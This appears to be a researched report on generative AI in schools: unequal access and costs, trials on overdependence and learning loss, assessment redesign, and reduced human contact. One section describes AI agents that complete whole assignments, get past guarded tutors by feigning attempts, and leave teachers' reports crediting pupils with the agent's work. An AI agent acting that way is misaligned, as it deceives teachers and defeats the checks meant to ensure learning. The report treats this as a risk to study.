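In the United States, richer districts are more likely to train teachers on AI. By autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had done so, against 39% of high-poverty ones, according to research by RAND reported in K-12 Dive. The share of all districts that had done so doubled in a year, but RAND expected the gap to persist. These figures count any training, whether it lasted an hour or a term, and a RAND researcher told Education Week that quality could vary. Becker Friedman Institute's *AI Diffusion Gaps* (2026) also shows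 a large gap in training between schools with more and fewer disadvantaged pupils. Only 64% of schools had offered any by 2025.

Most principals in that study had no written AI policy. Vilcarino (2026) reports in *Students Are Experiencing AI in Very Different Ways. Is That a Problem?* that 73% of the 693 educators in a late 2025 Education Week survey said their district had no districtwide AI initiative. A St. Louis teacher told Vilcarino that when districts don't specify tools, classes use general-purpose chatbots, whose age limits exclude some pupils.

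Pupils' training is unequal too. About six in ten students in OECD countries say a teacher has asked them to assess the quality of AI-generated information, but poorer students say so less often. The OECD warns that this gap could become a new social divide. Poorer pupils may also get less help at home. Students in almost every country reported less family support in 2025 than in 2022, and the decline was especially visible among disadvantaged students.

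### The cost for a school of 1,000

The main chatbot companies charge about $20 a month for a standard personal subscription. A school that bought one for each of 1,000 pupils would pay about $240,000 a year.

American public schools spend roughly $17,000 per pupil each year, or about $17 million for a school of 1,000. The Philippine Department of Budget and Management proposed 928.5 billion pesos for the education department in 2026. That is about 39,000 pesos for each of the country's roughly 24 million public school pupils, or about $670,000 for a school of 1,000 at 58 pesos to the dollar.

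| What the school buys for 1,000 pupils | Yearly cost | Share of American budget | Share of Philippine budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal subscriptions at $20 a month | $240,000 | 1.4% | 36% |
| Cheaper subscriptions at $5 a month | $60,000 | 0.4% | 9% |
| Bulk licences at $22 a year | $22,000 | 0.1% | 3% |
| A $200 laptop each, lasting four years | $50,000 | 0.3% | 7% |

The $5 price is typical of the reduced plans that companies have sold in some Asian countries. The bulk price comes from California State University, which agreed in 2025 to pay about $17 million over 18 months to provide ChatGPT Edu to some 520,000 students and staff. A Philippine school could not necessarily get the same price, and most of its budget goes on salaries. In Kenya, the official state grant to public secondary schools, which excludes teachers' salaries, has been about 22,000 shillings ($170) per pupil, which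 would not cover one standard subscription.

Schleicher finds that higher spending goes with better science results only up to about $85,000 per student over a school career. The Philippines spends much less than that, so diverting money from teachers or books to AI could do more harm there than in a rich country.

Lower subscription prices reduce the totals but not the ratio between the countries. If the standard subscription fell to $2 a month, it would take 3.6% of the Philippine budget and 0.14% of the American one, so the Philippine share would still be about 25 times as large. The price of using a given model has fallen quickly, but the standard ChatGPT subscription has cost $20 a month since 2023. Companies have mostly passed on the savings as better models and more generous free versions, which help any pupil who can get online. Laptops, electricity and internet connections do not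 become cheaper when models do. If accounts cost $2 a month, the laptops in the table would cost twice as much as the accounts.

### Poorer schools and the replacement of teachers

Cheap AI also raises the opposite worry, that poor schools will get too much of it. At today's standard price, replacing teachers with chatbots would make little financial sense in the Philippines, where the $240,000 for accounts would pay about 30 new teachers for a year, compared with about five in the United States. But at the bulk price, the accounts would cost a Philippine school about as much as three teachers, and after a further tenfold cut they would cost much less than one. Price cuts that let the school afford AI would therefore also make it more tempting to leave a teaching post empty.

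In most countries, disadvantaged schools report more staff shortages than advantaged ones. The stated purpose of the Philippine order is to use AI "without replacing human agency", and CoinGeek reports that AI is not allowed to replace teachers. Such a rule does more for classes that have a teacher than for those with a vacant post, where the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be an unqualified substitute. A ministry could publish staffing levels alongside AI use, so that people could see whether schools with more AI were losing teachers.

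### What the directives provide

Governments can address unequal access most directly by providing the tool themselves. Singapore's education ministry has added AI to its national learning platform, the Student Learning Space. One feature gives immediate feedback on short answers, and another guides pupils with questions. According to the OECD, teachers can read the conversations and limit the number of exchanges to discourage over-reliance. This approach removes subscription costs and gives every school the same controls, but pupils still need a device.

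In September 2025, Estonia began AI Leap, a public-private programme to give about 20,000 upper secondary pupils free access to chatbots and train their teachers. A national licence like this can secure a bulk price and good privacy terms, but it also makes schools dependent on a few suppliers, who may raise prices when the contract ends.

Under clause 4.1 of Australia's national framework, schools should use generative AI in ways that are inclusive and accessible for people with disability and from diverse backgrounds. Under clause 4.2, they should consider regional, rural and remote communities. Neither clause specifies who should pay. The National AI in Schools Taskforce lists equity among its six areas of work, but the only equity work in its 2024–25 plan was to scope possible research on how generative AI affects learning, particularly for historically disadvantaged students. New South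 Wales has done more by building its own chatbot, NSWEduChat, which it opened in late 2025 to public school pupils from Year 5.

DepEd says the Philippine order aims for "inclusive, safe, and meaningful learning experiences for all learners". According to GMA News, the order classes accessibility features as minimal risk, so schools may use them under ordinary IT controls. This is sensible because a pupil who needs text read aloud shouldn't have to wait for the safeguards that apply to automated grading.

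The department launched a national AI programme a month before the order. Newsbytes.PH (2026) reported that the programme would put training and safeguards ahead of rapid deployment, amid concerns that included uneven access. A training scheme with the ASEAN Foundation and Google is meant to reach 1.05 million students, 300,000 educators and 150,000 parents. The students are only about 4% of those in public schools, but the scheme also includes parents, whom most directives ignore. For remote areas, the proposed 2026 budget has 3 billion pesos for 200 new "Last Mile Schools" with solar power. This is about 0.3% of the department's budget, but the other measures can't work without electricity.

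The U.S. Department of Education added a provision on universal design to its grant priority after commenters asked for AI tools that work for disabled pupils, multilingual learners and poorer communities. In its reply, the department defined universal design as making products usable by people with the widest possible range of abilities, either directly or with assistive technology. However, the provision refers to "universal design for learning", a teaching framework that offers pupils several ways to receive information, show what they know and take part, while keeping expectations high. A lesson with text, audio and video could follow this framework even if its chatbot didn't work with a screen reader, though disability law would still apply.

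The provision is also optional, because a project needs to meet only one of the priority's many items. Applicants may propose AI for pupils below grade level, which could narrow gaps, or for gifted pupils, which could widen them. Some commenters asked for money to build capacity in rural schools. The department made no change, saying it would consider how to fund projects in future competitions. Competitive grants tend to favour districts with staff who can write applications, and a small rural district may have none.

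### Whether equal access brings equal benefit

Even if every pupil had the same tool, some could gain more from it. In a randomised trial in Edo State, Nigeria, published by the World Bank in 2025, Martín De Simone and colleagues gave secondary school pupils after-school English sessions with a chatbot and a teacher's guidance. Pupils at all levels gained, but girls gained more than boys. Pupils who had started with higher marks also gained more, which widened the gap between stronger and weaker pupils. One plausible reason is that stronger readers ask better questions and understand more of the answers.

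The same can happen with adults. In a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues offered an AI adviser over WhatsApp. Owners who had been doing well earned about 15% more, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The result shows that equal access can harm the people it was supposed to help, although the trial involved running a business rather than schoolwork.

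Giving AI tools to tutors instead of pupils may reduce inequality. In a 2024 American trial with about 1,800 pupils from under-served communities, Rose Wang and colleagues tested Tutor CoPilot, which suggests to human tutors what they might say next. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. The trial did not compare rich and poor pupils, but disadvantaged schools more often have inexperienced staff, so a tool that helps weaker tutors most could narrow the gap. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year, much less than a subscription for every pupil.

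Hossain, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy*, argue that the same tool can widen access or reinforce existing advantages, depending on how well the teacher understands AI. Their paper is conceptual, with no new data, but PISA results lend the argument some support. Students who often used AI to learn, and whose lessons taught them to judge its output, scored slightly higher in science than students who used it rarely or never. The OECD concludes that access without guidance is unlikely to help, though its data cannot prove that the lessons caused the difference.

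The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reported that in PISA, students who never or almost never used AI to draft written assignments scored 509 in science, compared with 481 for those who did so almost daily, after adjustment for socio-economic status. Weaker students may simply turn to AI more often, but the result still makes it hard to assume that every pupil without a chatbot is at a disadvantage.

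*PISA in Spain*, from the Catalan newspaper Ara, suggests that heavier AI use might explain why richer students' results have fallen more than poorer students'. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* confirms that the gap between the two groups narrowed after 2022 mostly because advantaged students' results fell. But the OECD does not attribute this to AI, and average reading scores had been falling since about 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. Nobody has yet separated the effect of AI from the many other possible causes.

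### Why a school ban may widen the gap

A school that bans chatbots in class cannot stop pupils from using them at home. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reported that 54% of American teenagers had used one for schoolwork. If pupils keep using chatbots at home, a ban removes only the use that teachers can supervise.

Suppose 80% of better-off pupils and 50% of poorer pupils learn at home how to check a chatbot's answers. If 60% of the remaining pupils in each group then learn this from a school course, the shares rise to 92% and 80%, and the gap falls from 30 percentage points to 12. If a ban cancels the course, the gap stays at 30 points.

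The course narrows the gap because it teaches what better-off pupils have often already learned. If the school instead gave every pupil an extra hour a week with a chatbot, and every hour were equally useful, all would gain equally and the gap would not change. Banning that hour would not widen the gap either. If the hour did more harm than good, a ban would most protect pupils who have no chatbot at home, since school would be their only exposure.

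The argument against bans is therefore much stronger for older pupils, who mostly have access already, than for young children. Its strength also depends on what the school bans. Pupils can use a printout for the mistake-finding exercise that Russia's ministry suggests, so they need no accounts and can do it even under a rule like the UAE's ban for under-13s.

Homework is harder to make fair. Valentine Torres, a high school teacher in Indiana, told Vilcarino that she teaches her students to use AI but assigns no homework that requires it. Nobody needs a paid account to complete her assignments, but a student who has one can still use it at home.

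## Overdependence and its effect on learning

A pupil who does her homework with a chatbot may hand in better work but learn less from it. Overdependence means relying on AI in a way that leaves a person less able to do the work without it, so researchers can't measure it from homework marks. They have to test people without the AI. Since 2023 they have done this with school pupils, undergraduates, programmers and other adults, and the results depend heavily on what people ask the AI to do.

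### How better work can mean less learning

Suppose a pupil is writing an essay on the causes of the First World War. She has to recall what she knows about the alliances, decide what to put first, and notice that her third paragraph contradicts her second. The purpose of the assignment is to make her do this work. If a chatbot writes the essay, it will probably be better, but she will have practised none of these things.

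Psychologists measured the value of effort in learning long before chatbots. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage, then either reread it or write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it scored slightly higher on a test, 81% against 75%. After a week, students who had reread the passage remembered 42% of it, while those who had practised recall remembered 56%. A test straight after a lesson can therefore miss a loss from easier study that appears later.

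*Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a research review by Microsoft, which sells AI to schools, warns that chatbots can harm memory and higher-order thinking when students use them to avoid the struggle of learning a skill.

"Overdependence" can also mean trusting wrong answers or losing a skill that one already has. Trusting wrong answers makes the work worse, but it should become rarer as models improve. On skill loss, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced a non-generative AI aid for colonoscopies. In examinations without the aid, the doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28% before its introduction to 22% afterwards. Teachers who let AI do their marking could lose skill in the same way. The main danger for pupils is that they never learn the skill at all.

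### A plain chatbot and a guarded tutor in Turkey

The best-known experiment took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested two mathematics tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4. One was a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT. The other was a guarded tutor, whose instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem and told the model to give hints but not the answer.

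Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then everyone took a closed-book exam. One group practised with a chatbot, one with a tutor, and one with only their books and notes. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The school places pupils in ordinary classes at random, so the three groups were comparable.

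| Group | Average practice score | Average exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded tutor | 65% | 32% |

Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than without AI. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, and the tutor group scored about the same as it. A teacher who saw only the practice scores, 42% with the chatbot and 28% without AI, would give extra help to the class without AI, although the chatbot class did worse on the exam and needed it more.

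Pupils who used the chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. The estimated loss was about 5 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1 to 10.

GPT-4 gave the right answer to these problems only about half the time, but its mistakes don't seem to explain much of the loss. Pupils did only slightly worse on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot usually got wrong, and for errors of logic, the most common kind, the difference could easily be due to chance. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that many used the chatbot as a "crutch". Unlike the chatbot, though, the guarded tutor had both the correct solutions and instructions to withhold them, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two.

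### Learning to code with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial by Anthropic in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. All then took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic reports average scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without it, although the gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The company calls this "17% lower", but in relative terms the AI group scored about a quarter lower, a larger loss than the 17% in Turkey. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance. Four people without AI never finished the second task, but their group still learned more. The gap was widest on questions about finding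 errors in code, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
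| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the other twelve averaged 33%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own way of working, the better programmers may have asked better questions. The trial also tested people within minutes, so it doesn't show whether they would have caught up after a month on the job.

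### Whether better models remove the loss

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models. A more accurate model will mislead pupils less often, but copying from it will also produce correct answers more often. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 in three experiments with 1,222 adults and gave it the solutions in advance. A participant could type "answer?" and get a correct reply at once.

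In the first experiment, which took about 13 minutes, people worked on twelve fraction problems with or without the assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and the other group 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying the assistant's answers.

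The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the assistant. The gap shrank, with AI users scoring 71% and the others 77%, and this smaller gap is the more reliable result. AI users also skipped more problems in both experiments, though the difference was not statistically significant in the second. The researchers see skipping as a loss of persistence, but it might also reflect annoyance at losing a tool, especially as participants' pay did not depend on right answers.

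In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these participants solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89%. Ignoring an assistant can't by itself make someone better at fractions than people who never had one, so these groups probably differed in ability or diligence to begin with. Such differences may also explain part of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

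Making AI easier to access doesn't seem to help learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people used AI more when it was easier to access, and those who asked for it did worse after it was removed. Model quality may matter less than expected, since *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others), found no significant difference between model versions.

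### A trial in which students learned more

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite of the Turkish result. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half, chosen at random, could use AI, and almost all who did used the GPT-4o account provided.

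The students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without AI straight afterwards. Some of this gain may come from cheating, because more of them admitted to breaking the rules during that test. The gain falls by nearly half when students who admitted it are excluded. A week later, when no one broke the rules, the students with access were still 3.9 points ahead, though that result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

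About 61% of the AI users worked with the chatbot rather than handing over the essay, mainly asking it to explain concepts. Another 9%, probably fewer than ten students, had it do the work. Their first essays received far higher marks than those of students without AI, but the essays they wrote alone a week later were no better. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) had also found no harm in a trial where beginners who had learned with OpenAI's Codex did about as well as others when they had to code without it a week later.

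The table gives the results of the main trials in standard deviations (SD) so that they can be compared. An effect of 0.2 SD would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

| Trial | Model | Time with the AI | Effect on scores without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | GPT-4 | Part of four 90-minute sessions | −0.19 SD, same session |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor | GPT-4 | Part of four 90-minute sessions | −0.01 SD, same session |
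| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o | Up to 35 minutes | −0.74 SD, same day |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | GPT-5 | Less than 15 minutes | −0.20 SD, at once |
| Contractor and Reyes | Mostly GPT-4o | Up to 35 minutes | +0.28 SD at once, +0.21 SD a week later |

Incentives may explain part of the difference. The Middlebury students knew that a test was coming and that their pay depended on how well they did. In Turkey, practice marks counted towards pupils' grades, which rewarded copying. The American programmers knew about the quiz too, but the researchers had told them to work as fast as they could.

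Study time is probably just as important. The Middlebury students had little reason to stop before their 35 minutes were up, so those with AI studied for as long as the others. Pupils at home can stop when they finish their homework, so those who use AI may spend less time studying.

### What happens over months of homework

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. The pupils chose their own tools, most often Doubao and DeepSeek. After six months of use, their homework scores were 18% higher and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. Their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Losses in the high-stakes entrance exams took about two years to reach their full size of 18% in the college exam and 24% in the high school exam.

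About four in five AI users finished their homework faster than even the quickest pupils without AI, and their homework scores were about the same as the models' own. These pupils accounted for most of the loss in exam performance. AI users who spent as long on homework as pupils without AI had similar exam results to them.

The study was not a randomised trial. It compared each pupil's results before and after starting to use AI with those of pupils who never started. If a pupil turned to a chatbot in the month she began to lose interest in school, any resulting drop in her results would look like an effect of the chatbot. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, which is suspiciously large. The estimated loss is 1.4 SD on the monthly average, or about half that when measured within single subjects, whereas the median effect of an educational intervention is about 0.1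 SD.

Time on homework has fallen in the United States too. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) used ten years of data from ALEKS, a mathematics platform owned by their employer, McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which a student can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that students must answer by drawing on a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time on the word problems fell by 27% among college students and 31% among high school pupils. It didn't change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

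A rough calculation shows how the Middlebury gain and the Chinese loss could both be real. Middlebury students without AI gained about 26 percentage points from the session, and access to AI added 7, so students with AI learned about 28% more in the same time. If the students with AI had cut their study time by 30%, as the Chinese pupils did, and learning were proportional to time, they would have learned about 90% as much as the students without AI (1.28 × 0.7).

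### Why the averages don't settle it

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other trials that tested people without AI and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, so the average trial does not show harm. But many of these trials used tools with guardrails or lessons designed around them, so they are weak evidence about a pupil using a general-purpose chatbot alone. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) reports a pooled gain of 0.14 SD in programming courses, with a margin of error from −0.18 to 0.47, which is compatible with a modest loss or a large gain.

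That analysis also includes studies in which students kept the AI during the test. For example, if half the studies in a pool did this and found a gain of 0.6 SD, while the other half took the AI away and found a loss of 0.2 SD, the average would be a gain of 0.2 SD, which hides the loss.

The most widely cited positive result comes from a 2025 meta-analysis of 51 studies, which found that ChatGPT greatly improved students' performance. Springer Nature retracted the meta-analysis in April 2026 over discrepancies in the analysis, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Any ministry that relied on it should review the evidence again.

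### How much guardrails help

The Turkish tutor prevented the loss but produced no gain, possibly because pupils lost interest once they realised it wouldn't give them the answer. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial designed to address this, run in March 2026 with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee. All practised mathematics for a class period on the same software, and a random half also had a guarded AI tutor. In some versions, pupils had to get three questions in a row right before they could move on, so an answer to one question wasn't enough.

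With the tutor, pupils attempted fewer questions but were more likely to get the next one right after a mistake. A week later, among pupils who had to get three in a row, those with the tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the first skill they had practised. The result is only marginally significant, but the comparison is a demanding one, since both groups had the same videos, feedback and worked solutions. (Trials that compare AI tutoring with ordinary teaching answer a different question.)

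Simpler measures can also work. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some users of an AI tool towards learning from it, with methods such as written advice, fixed sequences of prompts or compulsory note-taking. In four of them, those users later scored between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations higher than people who used the same tool without being steered. Written advice worked in one experiment and failed in another, where students pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but did no better in the exam.

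A well-designed chatbot doesn't necessarily improve learning. *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (Yunus, Gay and Lee, 2025) describes StudyBuddy, a chatbot that lecturers in Singapore's vocational colleges helped to design. It explained material step by step while students revised for exams, and the lecturers liked it because it answered repeated questions for them. Overall results did not improve significantly, and the gap between stronger and weaker students widened. The study was not randomised, so the chatbot may not have caused the wider gap.

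### The OECD's account

The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion to these trials, that doing a task well with generative AI "does not automatically lead to learning". It distinguishes general-purpose chatbots, which can improve students' work without helping them learn, from tools built for education or used with a clear teaching goal. It warns of "metacognitive laziness", in which students stop planning and checking their own thinking because the AI does it for them.

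The OECD's *How to effectively use generative AI in education* (2026) adds that losing productive struggle can reduce deep reading, sustained attention and perseverance. The evidence for this is weaker. The skipped fraction problems are some evidence of reduced perseverance, but only over a few minutes, and no randomised trial has followed pupils' attention or reading over years. In another article, the OECD recommends loosening restrictions as students get older, much as schools keep chemistry labs locked until students have been trained, and wants students to learn "to think before they prompt".

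### What the directives ask for

The Chinese Ministry of Education has the most detailed rules for pupils. It tells them to avoid simply copying AI content into homework, using AI where a task calls for personal expression, and turning to AI before they have consulted a textbook or another authoritative source. Primary pupils may not use open-ended generation on their own, and schools must "be vigilant against excessive reliance". Consulting the textbook first is good advice, because pupils then try to work something out before getting help. But the ministry gives teachers no way to check whether a pupil did so at home, and the results from the Chinese county suggest that most pupils would not consult the textbook first.

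The Philippine disclosure form asks learners for their prompts, so a teacher can see whether a learner asked for an explanation or an answer. This works only if the learner is honest and the teacher has time to read the prompts.

Russia's mistake-finding exercise addresses the risk that students will trust wrong answers, but not the risk that they will copy correct ones. In Denmark, each school's board chooses between a plain chatbot and a tutor with safeguards.

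England's product standards, which require hints before solutions, come closest to matching the experimental evidence. The guarded tutors in Turkey and Tennessee worked similarly, so a product that follows this rule will probably do less harm than a plain chatbot. However, both experiments took place in class, and the Turkish researchers had staff in the room to keep pupils off other websites. At home, a pupil who gets a hint from the school's tutor can open a general-purpose chatbot and get the answer.

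### How universities are redesigning assessment

Universities have less control over the tools and rely more on unsupervised essays. In 2024 Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading used AI to write answers to online psychology exams and submitted them under the names of 33 invented students. Markers failed to notice 94% of the AI-written answers, and on average gave the AI's work higher grades than real students' work.

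Forbidding AI does not reliably stop people from using it when they are unsupervised. In two early pilots for the coding trial, Shen and Tamkin told the group without AI not to use it. In the first pilot, 35% used it anyway, and in the second, after a stricter warning, about 25% did. Shen and Tamkin got a valid comparison only after changing recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens. The participants were paid volunteers with no degree at stake, so students may have a stronger reason to cheat but also more to lose.

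Some universities have therefore stopped trying to police every task. Since 2025 the University of Sydney has divided assessments into secure ones, which students complete under supervision, and open ones, in which they may use AI. Other institutions have brought back handwritten exams or added interviews with students about their essays.

The weight given to coursework affects whether a student can pass a course by relying on AI. Suppose coursework counts for 60% of the grade and a supervised exam for 40%. A student who has AI do all her coursework might get 75 for it and 30 in the exam. Her total would be 57, a comfortable pass at a university with a pass mark of 40, although she failed the only part she did herself. Requiring students to pass the exam separately prevents this.

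Supervised assessment has drawbacks. Exams reward speed and memory, and they disadvantage some disabled students. Interviews test understanding better, but interviewing 200 students for 15 minutes each takes 50 hours. A written exam also can't replace a dissertation that requires six months of research.

A final exam also doesn't ensure that students learn along the way. The Chinese pupils' college admission depended entirely on an exam, yet most of them apparently still outsourced their homework. Like the students in Turkey, some may not have noticed that this harmed their learning. Short unaided tests every week or two would show students what they can't do while there is still time to learn it.

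Tests taken without AI may also show who is using it well. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 competitive programmers on Codeforces, an online practice site. A practice style that the paper links to AI was associated with slower progress among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two major competitions. One explanation is that qualifying for those competitions screens out people who use AI as a substitute for practice.

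### When an agent does the whole assignment

Most rules on coursework are written for a student who types a question into an AI system, reads the reply and decides what to do with it. An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself. It can log in to a course website, read the instructions, find sources, write the essay, answer the quiz and submit both. Web browsers with built-in agents reached the public in 2025, and users soon posted videos of the agents completing online courses.

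This weakens several of the safeguards. A pupil required to declare their prompts may have only one to list, such as "do this week's assignments". Drafts and editing history are poor evidence of effort, since an agent can type an essay into a document in stages. An agent can also get past a guarded tutor that waits for a real attempt, by making the attempt, asking for a hint and responding to it. Any report the tool sent to the teacher would then credit the pupil with the agent's work, even if the pupil had never opened the exercise.

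Agents may also reduce learning more than chatbots do. In the coding trial, some participants spent several minutes writing one question, rereading the task as they did so. Shen and Tamkin think this effort helped the participants learn. They expect people to learn less with agents, which don't require that effort, but they did not test this.

A university can still set open assignments in which students direct an AI agent and check its work, a skill employers may want. But if the agent can also do the directing and checking, students can leave the whole assignment to it, as they can with an essay. The university therefore has to watch students do any task they must be able to do alone.

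### The comparison with calculators

Teachers' fears that calculators would ruin arithmetic proved mostly unfounded. In 2003 Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies and found that pupils who had used calculators in lessons did about as well as others in tests taken without calculators. A 1986 review by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart had found an exception at about age nine or ten, when pupils were still learning the basic operations and regular calculator use seemed to hold some of them back.

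The comparison with calculators is a fair reason not to assume that every labour-saving tool does harm. But a calculator only carries out the operation a pupil has chosen. To find the price of a £40 coat after a 15% discount and 20% tax, she has to work out that she needs 40 × 0.85 × 1.2. With a chatbot, she can skip that step by uploading a photo of the question. A chatbot can also write her history essay, so it affects practice in nearly every subject.

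When schools adopted calculators, they mostly taught arithmetic first, and many kept some tests without them. In England, pupils still sit one of their three GCSE mathematics papers without a calculator. The history of calculators therefore supports teaching a skill before allowing the tool more than it supports dropping restrictions on generative AI.

Even if pupils have AI for the rest of their lives, they need to learn many skills without it because later skills depend on them. A pupil who can't add fractions will struggle to follow a lesson on algebraic fractions, however good her chatbot is. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that something like this explains why the exam losses in China grew over time, as pupils who had skipped the early practice found later material harder to absorb. This helps answer a harder objection, that a test without AI measures something pupils will never need.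 Schools stopped teaching most pupils to find square roots by hand, for example, and few people miss it. The usual reply is that people need the skill to check the tool's answers, but this gets weaker as models make fewer mistakes in school mathematics.

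## Reduced contact between students, teachers and classmates

Generative AI can reduce students' contact with other people in three ways, even when it helps them learn. Teachers may replace some classroom talk with work on screens. Students who are stuck may ask a chatbot instead of a classmate or lecturer. Teenagers with a problem at home may confide in a chatbot instead of a friend.

Schools have the most influence over lesson time and over where students go for help, because they choose the classroom tools and set the work. Teenagers mostly confide in chatbots outside school, often through companion apps. Even if a ministry made every school product impersonal, students could still talk to a companion app in the evening.

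### Lesson time

Whether an AI tutor reduces contact depends on what it replaces. Pupils talk to each other less if they spend 20 minutes with the tutor instead of having a class discussion, but not if the tutor replaces silent worksheets. Replacing worksheets may also give the teacher more time with the pupils who are most stuck, because the tutor handles the simpler questions.

The most widely quoted evidence is a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports that half of about 1,000 high school students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. The table groups the students by how many uses of AI they reported at their school.

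| Statement | 0–1 uses | 2–3 uses | 4–6 uses | All students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI in class makes me feel less connected to my teacher | 46% | 48% | 56% | 50% |
| When I don't understand something, I would rather work with AI than a teacher | 25% | 38% | 52% | 38% |
| I or a friend used AI as a friend or companion | 23% | 38% | 63% | 42% |
| I or a friend had a romantic relationship with AI | 9% | 16% | 32% | 19% |

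Students' sense of being less connected depends surprisingly little on how much AI their school uses. Even among students who reported one use or none, 46% agreed that they felt less connected, though some were probably describing what they expect AI to do. With about 340 students in each group, the true gap between the lightest and heaviest use could be from about 2 to 18 percentage points. Students with formal support plans for a disability agreed more often than others (57% against 46%), which is worrying because many of them depend on a teacher who knows them well.

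The survey can't show that AI caused the feeling, because schools that use a lot of AI may differ in other ways, such as having larger classes. It also relied on how students said they felt and didn't measure how much time they spent talking to a teacher.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) used course records. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, such as practice tutors and role-play exercises, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to start using them immediately or a term later. Exam scores rose, while engagement did not detectably change (−0.05 SD, with a plausible range from −0.27 to 0.16).

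This is fairly good evidence that well-designed tools don't empty classrooms, but it doesn't rule out a moderate fall. Engagement records also varied between courses, with some instructors tracking attendance or participation in class and others tracking homework or time on the course website, which are poor measures of contact. In interviews, six of the 25 instructors who had used AI mentioned changes in how students used human support. One said that fewer students emailed about course logistics or came to office hours, when lecturers are free to answer questions.

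### Asking for help

The most detailed accounts of help-seeking come from computing students, who have found chatbots useful since they first appeared. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 undergraduates at seven North American universities in 2024. Thirteen said that AI now often mediated the help they sought from classmates. One woman who had never used a chatbot asked friends for a push in the right direction and got AI-generated code. Another student said that anyone who admits to struggling will probably be told to "just ChatGPT that instead".

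Eleven of the 17 had noticed effects on their community, such as isolation. Some described online group chats that had gone quiet because students no longer asked about homework there. This can also affect students who avoid AI. For example, if 20 classmates read the group chat and each has a 10% chance of answering a question, a student who asks one has an 88% chance of getting at least one reply. If 15 of those classmates leave because they now use a chatbot, the chance falls to 41%.

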